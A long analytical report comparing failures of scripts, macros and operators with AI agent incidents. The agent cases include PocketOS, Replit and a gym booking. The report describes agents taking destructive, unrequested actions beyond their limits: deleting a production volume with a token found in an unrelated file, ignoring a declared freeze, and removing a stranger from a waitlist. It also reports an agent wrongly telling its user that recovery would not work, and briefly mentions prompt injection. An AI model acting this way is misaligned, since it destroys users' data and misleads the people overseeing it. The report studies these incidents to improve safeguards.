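# Do AI assistant incidents differ in kind from failures of older automation?

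## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in kind?

An AI agent is an AI assistant that chooses its own steps and acts through tools. The tool may be a command line, which runs typed commands directly on a computer; an API, through which one program sends requests to another; or a mailbox. Companies and private users now let agents change live systems, and some agents have deleted databases, gone beyond their instructions or entered systems that nobody had given them access to. Accidents like these happened long before language models existed. People therefore disagree about whether the new incidents are the same kind of failure, which the old remedies will prevent, or whether software that works out its own course of action fails in ways that those remedies miss.

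Part of the dispute is about words, so it helps to settle those first.

### Scripts, macros and agents

A script is a fixed list of commands that a computer runs as written. A shop might have one that starts every night, copies the day's sales file to a second disk and deletes copies older than thirty days. A macro is a small program inside a document or application, and it runs with the user's authority. A spreadsheet might have one that, when the user clicks a button, turns each row into an invoice and emails it from the user's account.

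An agent starts from an instruction in ordinary language. The shop's owner might type "free up some space on the office computer", which names no files. A large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce more text, receives the instruction and writes a command, perhaps one that lists the largest folders. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write the next command. This loop continues until the model reports that the task is complete or some limit stops it. *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows by how the steps are chosen. A workflow calls the model along "predefined code paths", whereas in an agent the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic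 recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can write down the steps beforehand.

Anyone can read the shop's script before it runs and see that it will delete old copies from one folder, but the agent's commands do not exist in advance, so a reviewer has only the instruction, the access and whatever the agent has done so far. A good run is also weaker evidence about the next run for the agent than for the script. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, points out that identical prompts can lead to different actions, in part because the model's output is partly random.

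Scripts and agents differ most when they meet an obstacle. If the second disk is full, a script either stops with an error or runs its next line anyway, depending on how its author wrote it. An agent may look for another way to do the task, which is often exactly what the user wants. But in August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report of an unwanted workaround, in which an assistant reserved gym classes outside the period the gym permitted and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

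No sharp line separates the two kinds of software. An agent can write a script and run it, and a programmer can put a language model inside a workflow whose steps never vary. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a scale, measured by how much work a system completes between points of human involvement. "AI agent" here means a system at the upper part of that scale.

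### Access and review

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system, and its scope is what it allows. For example, the password to a shared mailbox is a credential, and its scope might be only reading messages, or also sending and deleting them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of scope that is too wide. In one, a calendar bot can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In the other, an email assistant can write to any inbox. Either might run for years without trouble, which is one reason people leave the extra permissions in place.

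A permission failure is an incident that was possible because the actor had, inherited or found more access than the task needed. A process failure is an incident that was possible because a review, approval, test or backup was missing, ineffective or skipped. Many incidents are both. Suppose the shop's owner gives the nightly clean-up the administrator's password, and one night it deletes the accounts. The password made the deletion possible, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made it an inconvenience rather than a disaster.

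The standard remedy for excess access is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so they were concerned with honest mistakes as well as attackers. The principle has long been taught to computer security students, and Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*, reproduce the original page. That page also recommends, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough to defeat it. The paper's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opening for human judgment. Much the same thing is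 now called an approval step, where a person must agree before an action goes ahead.

Least privilege is easier to apply to a script than to an agent, because anyone can tell from a script's commands which files it will touch. If nobody knows which steps an agent will take to "free up some space", the minimum access it needs is also uncertain, and it is tempting to grant plenty and see what happens. The rule still applies, since the owner can block access to the accounts folder whatever the agent does, but setting the minimum becomes a judgment about an open-ended task.

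### The two positions

The first position is that weak access controls and review cause these incidents, whoever or whatever acts. Arthur argues this in *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, a developer blog post that traces many incidents to faults such as a missing test, an over-broad token or a backup on the same volume as the data. When an agent destroyed a production database, the live one a business depends on, Arthur wrote that its write access to production was "the entire incident". Amazon reasoned similarly when it blamed an outage involving its Kiro coding agent on a misconfigured role, which it said could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The six agencies behind the joint guidance also want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, since AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". This view is attractive because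 the fixes already exist and don't depend on better models. However, Arthur's list is better as illustration than as evidence, because it is one blogger's selection and includes an expired security certificate and a faulty data format, neither of which involved a decision by a model.

The second position is that an actor that interprets, improvises and reports on its own work is a new source of failure. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that carries out a logical plan on the wrong system because the production and staging environments (staging is the copy used for testing) have similar names. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes an agent that is supposed to move an appointment, cancels the old slot before confirming a new one, and then finds nothing free. Conventional log monitoring does not detect the fault, which lies in the order of the steps. *What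 Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding assistants, lists deception and false assurance among the failures it found, and argues that a user's oversight degrades quickly once the agent's status reports are unreliable. On this view, a company that fixes its permissions limits the damage an agent can do but does not address why the agent does it.

ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database* quotes opposing views of the incident. Aaron Rose of Check Point calls an agent a new kind of identity, "one that thinks rather than executes", while Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". Both firms sell security products, so neither man is neutral. But Guccione's description is useful because it includes two causes. Excess access made the deletion possible, and the agent chose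 to carry it out. Evidence for one cause does not refute the other, so the agent's choice can still matter even if an access token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss, and excess access can still matter even if the agent did something bizarre.

Whether an agent's failures are new also depends on what the agent is compared with. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* contrasts agents with traditional software, which typically fails in "predictable" ways. That contrast makes traditional software sound safer than it is. A script with the wrong server name in its settings can wreck a production system as badly as an agent can. Employees, like agents, interpret instructions, improvise and report on their own work, so a failure that no script could produce may still be familiar to anyone who has managed people.

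### Three tests

The tests below therefore compare AI assistants with both scripts and employees. They are working criteria written for this report and have no official standing. A reader using different criteria would classify some incidents differently.

1. Would a script or an employee with the same access have produced the same outcome?
2. Does the causal chain contain a step that neither would take?
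3. Would the usual safeguards have failed to stop it?

A yes to the first question is evidence of an old kind of failure, and a yes to the second or third is evidence of a new kind. An incident differs in kind in the full sense only when the answer to the first question is no and the answers to the other two are yes.

The first test has a precedent in medicine. NHS England's *Being fair tool*, a questionnaire used after patient safety incidents, opens with a "substitution test", which asks whether the person's peers, meaning staff with similar training and a similar amount of experience, would have done the same thing in that situation. If they would, reviewers continue examining the system. Who counts as a peer matters here too. Some script could reproduce any incident, since one can always copy the commands the agent ran. The fair comparison is with a script that somebody would plausibly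 have written for the task, or with an employee of ordinary competence doing the same job. Even then, a yes shows only that others could have reached the same outcome, not how often they would have.

Under the second test, an incident differs in kind only if the route to the harm includes a step that neither a script nor a person would take. When a password does not work, a script does not look for another one, but a person might, so looking for one would not count. The test is easy to fudge in either direction, because people have done almost everything at least once. The sensible standard is what people do in ordinary work, excluding sabotage.

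The third test is how well the usual safeguards (least privilege, approval steps, tests, backups and monitoring) would have performed if they had been in place and working. If a company kept no separate backup, its loss is not evidence that backups are useless against agents. This test bears most directly on where to spend money, because a familiar remedy that works is still the one to use when the cause is strange.

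The gym booking shows that the answers can differ. A booking script would probably have stopped at the gym's time limit. A human assistant asked to get someone into a class would have been very unlikely to remove a stranger from the waiting list. So the first answer looks like no and the second close to yes. On these facts the cause was new, but an old remedy should have worked. A booking system that checked whether each request came from somebody entitled to make it should have refused both changes, so the third answer is also no. These are judgments from a short public notice, and a fuller account might change them.

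### When a difference of degree is enough

An agent can be the bigger danger even when all three answers point to an old failure. In an invented example, an employee makes twenty changes a day to a live system, and one change in ten thousand goes badly wrong. That is an average of one disaster every 500 working days, or about two years. An agent with the same error rate that makes two thousand changes a day has a disaster every five days on average. Arrangements that were adequate for the employee would not work for the agent.

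Differences of degree can also change the answer to the third test. A colleague who can read twenty changes a day with some attention will at most glance at each of two thousand. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the processes of an agentic system can outpace human monitoring. Wang and colleagues point to older research on automated recommendations, in which people assigned to check the recommendations came to accept them without the intended scrutiny. An approval step may thus stop working simply because of volume, even though each mistake is of a kind the reviewer would have caught with fewer changes to check.

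The official guidance contains support for both views. In its conclusion, which ASIS International quotes, the agencies write that the risks of agents "extend beyond those associated with traditional software", which suggests a difference in kind. They also write that greater autonomy "amplifies the impact of design flaws", which describes a difference of degree. Wang and colleagues found something similar to this amplification in 695 documented incidents. All twelve of their failure types occurred at both low and high autonomy, but the form of the failure, its reach and the chance of undoing it changed. Their low-autonomy cases are still AI systems, many of them presumably chatbots, so the study compares AI systems with different levels of autonomy and doesn't show how agents differ from scripts.

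The answer may also differ from one incident to another. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events, of which 92 are no-adversary failures, meaning that nobody attacked or tricked the system. Other incidents start with an attacker. In prompt injection, for example, someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Ordinary programs have long had a related weakness, the confused deputy, in which an outsider gets a program to use its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. An agent deleting a database by mistake involves a different causal chain from an attacker emptying a mailbox through an agent, and different safeguards protect against each.

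The records also differ in what they can prove. A generative AI system acted as an agent in 336 of the registry's records, and 81 of those involved realized harm, meaning an actual consequence for some party. Most of the responsible disclosures and research demonstrations showed only that harm was possible. Such a demonstration can be good evidence on the second test, because anyone can inspect the odd step. It is often weaker evidence on the third, because a researcher's test system may lack the approvals, backups and monitoring that a working company would have.

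## How did scripts, macros and their operators fail before AI agents?

Companies that run large online services often publish a postmortem after a serious outage, a written account of what happened and why. A company may leave out the worst of it, but many postmortems are embarrassing enough to be believable, and a regulator investigated the most expensive failure below. No attacker caused the damage in any of these cases, although spammers and a troll played a small part in one.

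### Commands that reached the wrong target

In January 2015, users of Steam, Valve's computer game store, discovered that a script in its Linux version could erase all their files. *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (bit-tech, 2015) traced the bug to a line meant to empty Steam's own data folder. The line read the folder's location from a variable, a named store for a value. When the folder was missing, the variable was empty, and the line became an instruction to delete everything in the file system. One user lost every file they owned on the machine, including the contents of an external backup drive.

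CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* reports that a comment just above the line reads "Scary!", so the programmer apparently knew it was dangerous. The script ran with the user's permissions, so it could not delete the operating system, but nothing else limited the damage. Valve said that a "handful of users" had encountered the bug, that it could not reproduce the problem, and that it was adding checks, according to TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*.

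In May 2023, a routine clean-up job went wrong in a similar way at Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service that companies use to store code and manage software projects. Microsoft's engineers take snapshots of databases to investigate problems, and the job deletes old snapshots every day. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*, Microsoft had replaced an outdated code library, which produced a large pull request (a set of code changes that colleagues review before it takes effect) full of mechanical substitutions. One of them replaced a call that deletes a database with a call that deletes the server hosting it. Microsoft first ran the new code internally without trouble, apparently because no snapshot there was old enough to trigger the bug. In Brazil, the job found an old enough snapshot and deleted the server, along with 17 production databases.

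Microsoft lost no data, but the service was down for more than ten hours. Techzine explains that recovery was delayed partly because customers of Azure's database service, including Microsoft's own DevOps team, cannot restore a deleted server themselves and must wait for Azure's engineers. This was both a process failure, since the review missed the substitution, and a permission failure, since a job that only needed to delete databases could also delete servers.

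In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, accidentally deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers with a script that had no bug. The company wanted to remove an old app from its customers' sites. According to Atlassian (2022), the team that requested the deletion gave the team that ran it the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the app. The API accepted either kind and deleted whatever the identifier pointed to, without warning whether it was a site or an app.

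Colleagues had reviewed which part of the API the script called and how, but had not checked the identifiers. A test in staging could not have caught the mistake, because the identifiers did not exist there. Atlassian first ran the script on 30 sites, which went well because someone had collected those identifiers before the misunderstanding. According to *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* (iTnews), staff also mistakenly ran the script in the mode that deletes sites permanently, instead of the one that keeps them recoverable.

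The run took 23 minutes. The first customer complained after eight, when about 575 sites had not yet been deleted, if the script worked at an even pace. But Atlassian's monitoring showed nothing wrong because the deletions went through a standard workflow. Staff connected the complaint with the script only 52 minutes after it had finished. Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But it had no way to restore hundreds of sites at once, so some customers waited up to 14 days. Some could not file a support ticket in the normal way because the script had also deleted their contact details.

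Atlassian promised to introduce soft deletes, which can be undone for a set period, everywhere. It had also reduced the number of services that can perform deletions, according to its *PIR update November 2022* (2022).

Some failures began when an operator entered one wrong value. On 28 February 2017 an Amazon Web Services employee was following an established written procedure to remove a few servers that supported billing for S3, the company's storage service. The employee was authorised to do this but entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed many more servers than intended. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), two other parts of S3 depended on those servers, including the index that records where every stored object is. Both needed a full restart, which took longer than expected because nobody had fully restarted them in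 the larger regions for many years. S3 was back to normal after four hours and 17 minutes. For the first two hours the company could not properly update its public status page because the page's control panel depended on S3.

Calling this operator error is partly a matter of judgment. The employee made the mistake, but Amazon Web Services changed the tool, which now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a part of S3 below its minimum capacity. A similar typing error by anyone should therefore do much less harm.

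Failures like these have continued alongside those of AI agents, so ordinary scripts are still a current point of comparison. On 2 February 2026, a recurring Microsoft job that disables anonymous access to storage accounts did so on accounts that needed it, because its targeting data was out of sync. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that the affected accounts included many that hold software packages for customers' virtual machines.

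### Two deleted databases

On 5 April 2017 an automated test deleted the main database of DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. Someone had configured the test with production credentials, and DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th 2017 outage* (2017) describes the cause as an "engineer-driven configuration error". GitHub, a code-hosting company, had earlier made nearly the same mistake. Its test suite destroys and recreates a database before every run so that each test starts clean. GitHub's *Today's Outage* recounts how an engineer's configuration error pointed the suite at the production database, which the suite then destroyed and recreated.

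DigitalOcean's staff discovered the deletion within three minutes of the first alerts and began recovery four minutes later. They had a time-delayed replica, a copy of the database deliberately kept behind the original so that a deletion does not reach it at once. Customers could not create or manage servers for four hours and 56 minutes, mostly because copying the data was slow. Servers already running continued to work, and the company lost no data.

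GitLab, another code-hosting company, had lost its main database two months earlier, with much worse results. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why with unusual frankness. GitLab had a primary database and a secondary one that copied it. That evening, a surge of spam and a background job deleting an employee's account overloaded the primary, and the copying stopped. Staff had accidentally scheduled the account for removal after a troll reported the employee for abuse. To restart the copying, an engineer had to empty the data folder on the secondary and run a program to refill it.

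The program produced no useful output and appeared to hang. It was waiting for the primary to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's official documentation made this clear. An engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and started emptying the folder again, this time on the primary by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

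GitLab had several kinds of backup on paper, and the incident exposed a problem with almost all of them:

- The daily backup had been failing because it used the wrong version of the database software, and the storage folder was empty.
- The failed backups triggered warning emails, but the receiving mail server rejected them.
- Staff had not switched on disk snapshots for the database servers, because they assumed the other backups were enough.
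- The secondary was useless because an engineer had already emptied it.

GitLab recovered using a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without it, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of data. The service was still down for about 18 hours, and users lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. No one was responsible for the backups, so they weren't tested regularly.

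DigitalOcean and GitLab suffered the same initial loss, one through an automated test and the other through a person typing a command. Having a working copy affected the outcome far more than whether a person or a program caused the loss. GitLab reached a similar conclusion and chose to concentrate on recovery and on making it obvious which server an engineer is using. It decided against banning dangerous commands because a ban would cover only one of the many ways to lose data.

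### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Backups cannot undo a trade with somebody else. Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

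The router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, but nobody noticed because the function was not in use.

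In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes.

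Starting an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

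Staff suspected the new code and tried to fix the problem by removing it from the seven servers where it was working, but those servers then ran Power Peg as well.

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The firm lost about $10 million for each minute the router ran. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Regulators described this danger more than a decade before the same concern came up about AI agents. The SEC also thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. In October 2011, Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live prices. It fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send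 erroneous orders.

### Spreadsheets and macros

Spreadsheet failures are usually harder to notice. Raymond Panko's review *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* reports that auditors found errors in the large majority of the working spreadsheets they examined. In experiments, people got a few per cent of cells wrong, which Panko considered typical of human performance on tasks of similar difficulty. Even if only one formula in a hundred is wrong, and the mistakes are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

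A macro can then repeat the error on every row or email it to every customer, using the user's permissions as macro viruses did.

The best-known public case is England's loss of Covid-19 test results. In early October 2020, Public Health England announced that its daily totals had omitted 15,841 positive cases from the previous week or so. An automated process had been loading laboratory results into an old Excel file format that holds about 65,000 rows, and it dropped whatever did not fit. The people tested had received their results, but contact tracers did not receive the cases until staff recovered the missing records, so many contacts of infected people learned days late that they had been exposed.

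No one in this case had excessive access or gave a destructive command. The missing safeguard was a check comparing the number of records going in with the number coming out. Knight lacked essentially the same check on the orders entering and leaving its router.

### How typical are these cases?

Famous incidents are a poor sample. Companies write long postmortems about dramatic failures, and companies that write postmortems may be better run than those that don't. Systematic studies of outages give some idea of how typical the causes are, although they cover all outages, including those caused by broken hardware and networks.

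In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) examined the failure records of three large internet services. Operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of them, and configuration mistakes were the most common kind of operator error. The wrong credentials at DigitalOcean were therefore a common type of mistake, even if deleting the main database is an uncommon result. The sample is small, and it dates from a time when people did by hand much of what scripts do now.

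Gunawi and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied a wider sample of 597 outages at 32 services between 2009 and 2015, drawn from news reports and public postmortems. They asked why services still went down when they had spare copies of nearly everything, and largely attributed this to failures in the recovery machinery, which is itself software. The service may not detect the fault, the code that switches to the spare may have a bug, or the spare may not work. GitLab's empty backup folder is a good example, though it happened after the study.

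These findings support the view that missing checks and poor recovery cause many failures, whether a person or software is acting. They don't rule out further causes specific to AI agents, because neither study included any.

### Older automation also surprised its operators

In one sense, Power Peg did what its code specified, but nobody at Knight predicted its behavior or could work out what it was doing while it ran. Researchers who study how people work with machines had described this problem long before Knight's losses.

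In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left to watch the machine and do whatever the designers could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part. But people cannot watch attentively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators also rarely run the process by hand, and do so even less as the automation improves, so they lose the skill they need to take over when something has already gone wrong.

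Nobody at Amazon Web Services had practice restarting S3's index, because it had been so reliable. Knight relied on people watching a screen to notice when limits were breached, but the screen did not show the limits.

*Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) draws largely on research in airliner cockpits. An automation surprise happens when the automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. For example, a flight computer can change modes when the aircraft reaches a certain height, without the pilot touching anything at that moment. If the display barely shows the change, the pilot goes on acting as though the old mode were active. The surprise happens because the system can act without a new command, the operator does not fully understand it, and it gives poor feedback about what it is doing.

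All three factors were present at Knight. At GitLab, unclear feedback alone was enough to cause the failure. A program that was waiting as designed looked exactly like one that was stuck, so an engineer tried to fix a problem that did not exist and deleted the database in the process.

Lorin Hochstein, a software reliability specialist, applied this line of thought to AI agents in August 2026, in Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He was responding to Boris Tane's proposal that agents should be the first to respond when an online service breaks, and should call a person only when they are stuck. Tane has founded a company on this idea. Hochstein regards such an agent as a control system, which observes another system and acts to keep it healthy. Under Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, a controller that must cope with many different situations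 has to be complex itself. The complexity that makes an agent useful for the job therefore also makes it harder for people to reason about.

Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many problems, but he worries about the ones they cannot fix. Tane assumes that the agent will then call a person, whereas Hochstein expects that it may try a repair, make matters worse and try again. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done, perhaps while the agent is still making changes. He cites two air disasters as precedents for complex control systems making failures worse. On Air France 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the crew lost control after suddenly having to fly by hand. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

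This is a forecast, and Hochstein offers no case of an on-call agent doing what he describes. His precedents also weaken the claim that agents are different in kind, since neither aircraft used a language model. A reader commenting on his post brought up Knight Capital, where people made the harmful repair.

But the precedents do not cover Hochstein's further claim that agents pursue goals in ways people would not, and that better models will become harder to predict instead of more human. He argues that people can usually guess what a colleague will do because an unpredictable employee would not last long. If he is right, experience of managing people will be a poor guide to managing agents, and automation will surprise people more often and in stranger ways.

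Agent failures can also be harder to investigate than failures of older automation. At Knight, investigators could identify the missed server, the reused setting and the missing counter, and anyone who recreated those conditions should have got the same flood of orders. The flood surprised people because they didn't know enough about the software. An agent's actions can vary from run to run, so an investigator can have the full record of its commands and still be unable to say whether it would do the same again. That makes it harder to know whether a fix has worked.

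### Conditions to check later incidents against

The software did not devise a way around an obstacle in any of these incidents. Only people improvised, as at GitLab and Knight. An AI agent that improvises is therefore doing something that the operators of these scripts did but the scripts themselves did not. The conditions below recur across the older cases. If they fully explain an AI agent incident, it is probably an old kind of failure.

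1. **Excess authority.** The actor could reach more than the task required. Microsoft's clean-up job could delete a server, and DigitalOcean's test could log in to production.
2. **Targets that are easy to confuse.** The same command worked on an app or a whole site at Atlassian, and on the spare or the live database at GitLab.
3. **A check that missed the relevant fact.** Atlassian's reviewers did not look at the identifiers, and Microsoft's internal run had not exposed the faulty deletion. A review that fails to stop an agent is thus nothing new in itself, unless it would have stopped a script making the same change.
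4. **No limit on size or speed.** Knight's router had no automatic stop, and the S3 tool removed too many servers too quickly.
5. **Warnings that reached nobody.** Knight's staff did not read the 97 emails, and GitLab's mail server rejected the backup alerts.
6. **No tested way back.** GitLab's daily backups did not exist, and Atlassian's could not restore hundreds of sites together.
7. **A wrong picture of what the software was doing.** It led GitLab's engineer to empty a folder that needed no emptying, and Knight's staff to remove the code that worked.

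## When an AI agent deletes a database, would a script with the same access have done it?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of Railway, a hosting company. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident a day later in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They disagree about blame, but both give the same delete command and say that the agent ran it with a token it had found in a stored file. Neither account includes the log of the agent's session, so the early steps below rely on Crane's account.

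### PocketOS, step by step

The list marks each step by who else could have taken it.

1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging. A script or a person could have done the same.
2. It met a credential mismatch, which Crane does not describe further. Presumably a password or key was not the one the system expected. Scripts meet this obstacle all the time, and most would have stopped with an error.
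3. It set about deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked for this. A person might try it, but a script would do so only if its author had written the deletion in advance. Here it needed the agent's own choice.
4. It looked for a token that would authorise the deletion, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. A person might do this too, though many would ask first. An ordinary script would not, so this step also needed the agent's own choice.
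5. The token had a much wider scope than Crane knew. He had created it to add and remove web addresses for his services, but it could also delete production volumes. It would have given a script or a person the same power.
6. The agent sent one delete request for a volume that held production data. Railway's API carried it out at once, without asking for confirmation. A script or a person could have sent the same request with the same result.
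7. The volume's backups disappeared along with it, because Railway stored them on the same volume, according to Crane. That would have happened whoever sent the request.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Five of the seven steps could appear in an account of an older failure. The other two, the plan to delete a volume and the search for a token, are how a problem in staging came to affect production. A script that hit the same mismatch would probably have left an error message for someone to read later.

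Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower scopes. Crane writes that it has none and that customers have asked for them for years. Abdelwahab writes that narrower scopes did exist, but that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced a token for the whole account. They may mean different kinds of scope. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to a single project or environment, while Crane wanted to limit what a token can do, such as letting it change web addresses but not delete volumes. A token for the production project alone might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume. On either account, this was a permission failure, and Railway's design contributed to it.

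### The same delete call, eleven days earlier

The closest comparison is a post on Railway's own support forum, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). On 13 April 2026 a customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer used the same API call to delete one of them, mistakenly chose the one that held the production data, and asked whether Railway could recover it. An employee replied that the call performs an "immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", as the documentation stated. Deletions made through Railway's web dashboard already had a 48-hour recovery window.

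The post doesn't say whether an AI tool was involved, so it isn't a clear example of human error. It still includes most of what went wrong at PocketOS: a fault, a plan to fix it by deleting a volume, the wrong target and a call that couldn't be undone. The customer doesn't mention searching for a token. The post also shows that Railway staff had seen the danger of this call before the agent used it, and had treated it as documented behaviour.

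Abdelwahab argues that agents use the API differently from people. "A human running a CLI [command-line] command knows why they're running it," he writes, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. He offers no figures for either claim, and people fared worse than he suggests in older incidents. GitLab's engineer knew the reason for emptying the folder but was connected to the wrong server. Knight Capital's staff kept going and spread the fault to seven more servers.

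### Railway recovered the data

Early reports described the loss as permanent, and some entries in incident collections still do. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists "significant data loss" among the harms. Crane also believed the data was lost when he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion. Railway had not been able to tell him whether it could be recovered, and the newest backup he could reach was three months old.

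But Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. According to ABC News' *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. The restoration happened on the Sunday, although Crane had tagged Cooper in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion.

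On Saturday morning, before the data was restored, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS had about two days of disruption instead of losing three months of data, because there was a copy that its founder didn't know about. Railway has since extended the dashboard's 48-hour soft delete to deletions made through the API.

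### Instructions are not access controls

Crane stresses that he had paid for a leading model and given it explicit safety rules. Cursor's own instructions to the model were also supposed to prevent destructive actions. One rule he quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the agent's deletion of a volume through an API. A competent employee would have understood that a ban on irreversible changes to code also applies to the customers' database.

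Crane concludes that written rules like these are "advisory, not enforcing". In older software, by contrast, a programmer who writes a check into a script can expect it to run every time. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands. Crane accuses the company of overselling them, but nobody outside Cursor has explained why they did not stop this command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

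Written instructions mattered even more in a better-known case from nine months earlier. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app on Replit, where users describe what they want in ordinary language and an agent writes the code. After nine days, the agent deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

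Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and according to SaaStr he had repeated the instruction in eleven warnings in capital letters. Software companies usually enforce a freeze by blocking changes technically, but SaaStr says this was impossible on Replit, so the freeze was only a request. A nightly script would also run during such a freeze unless somebody switched it off, because it never receives the request. Lemkin's agent did receive it, as an employee would, but ran a destructive command anyway, which few employees would do after eleven warnings.

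SaaStr considers the biggest problem to be that the agent's development work and the live app shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. GitHub and DigitalOcean exposed their live databases to test software through a configuration error, but on Replit shared access was how the product normally worked. A conventional script that cleared test data between runs could have destroyed the same records.

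It is harder to establish how strange the agent's behaviour was. The Stack (2025) points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" overstates the status of a quickly built test project. An earlier instruction may have conflicted with the freeze, or the agent may have lost track of the freeze during a very long session, but outsiders cannot tell without the log.

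Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the project back to an earlier state, which the agent had wrongly told him would not work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025), and the company began separating development databases from live ones. Replit says the agent now reads the live database through a read-only copy, so the protection no longer depends on whether the agent follows an instruction.

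### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

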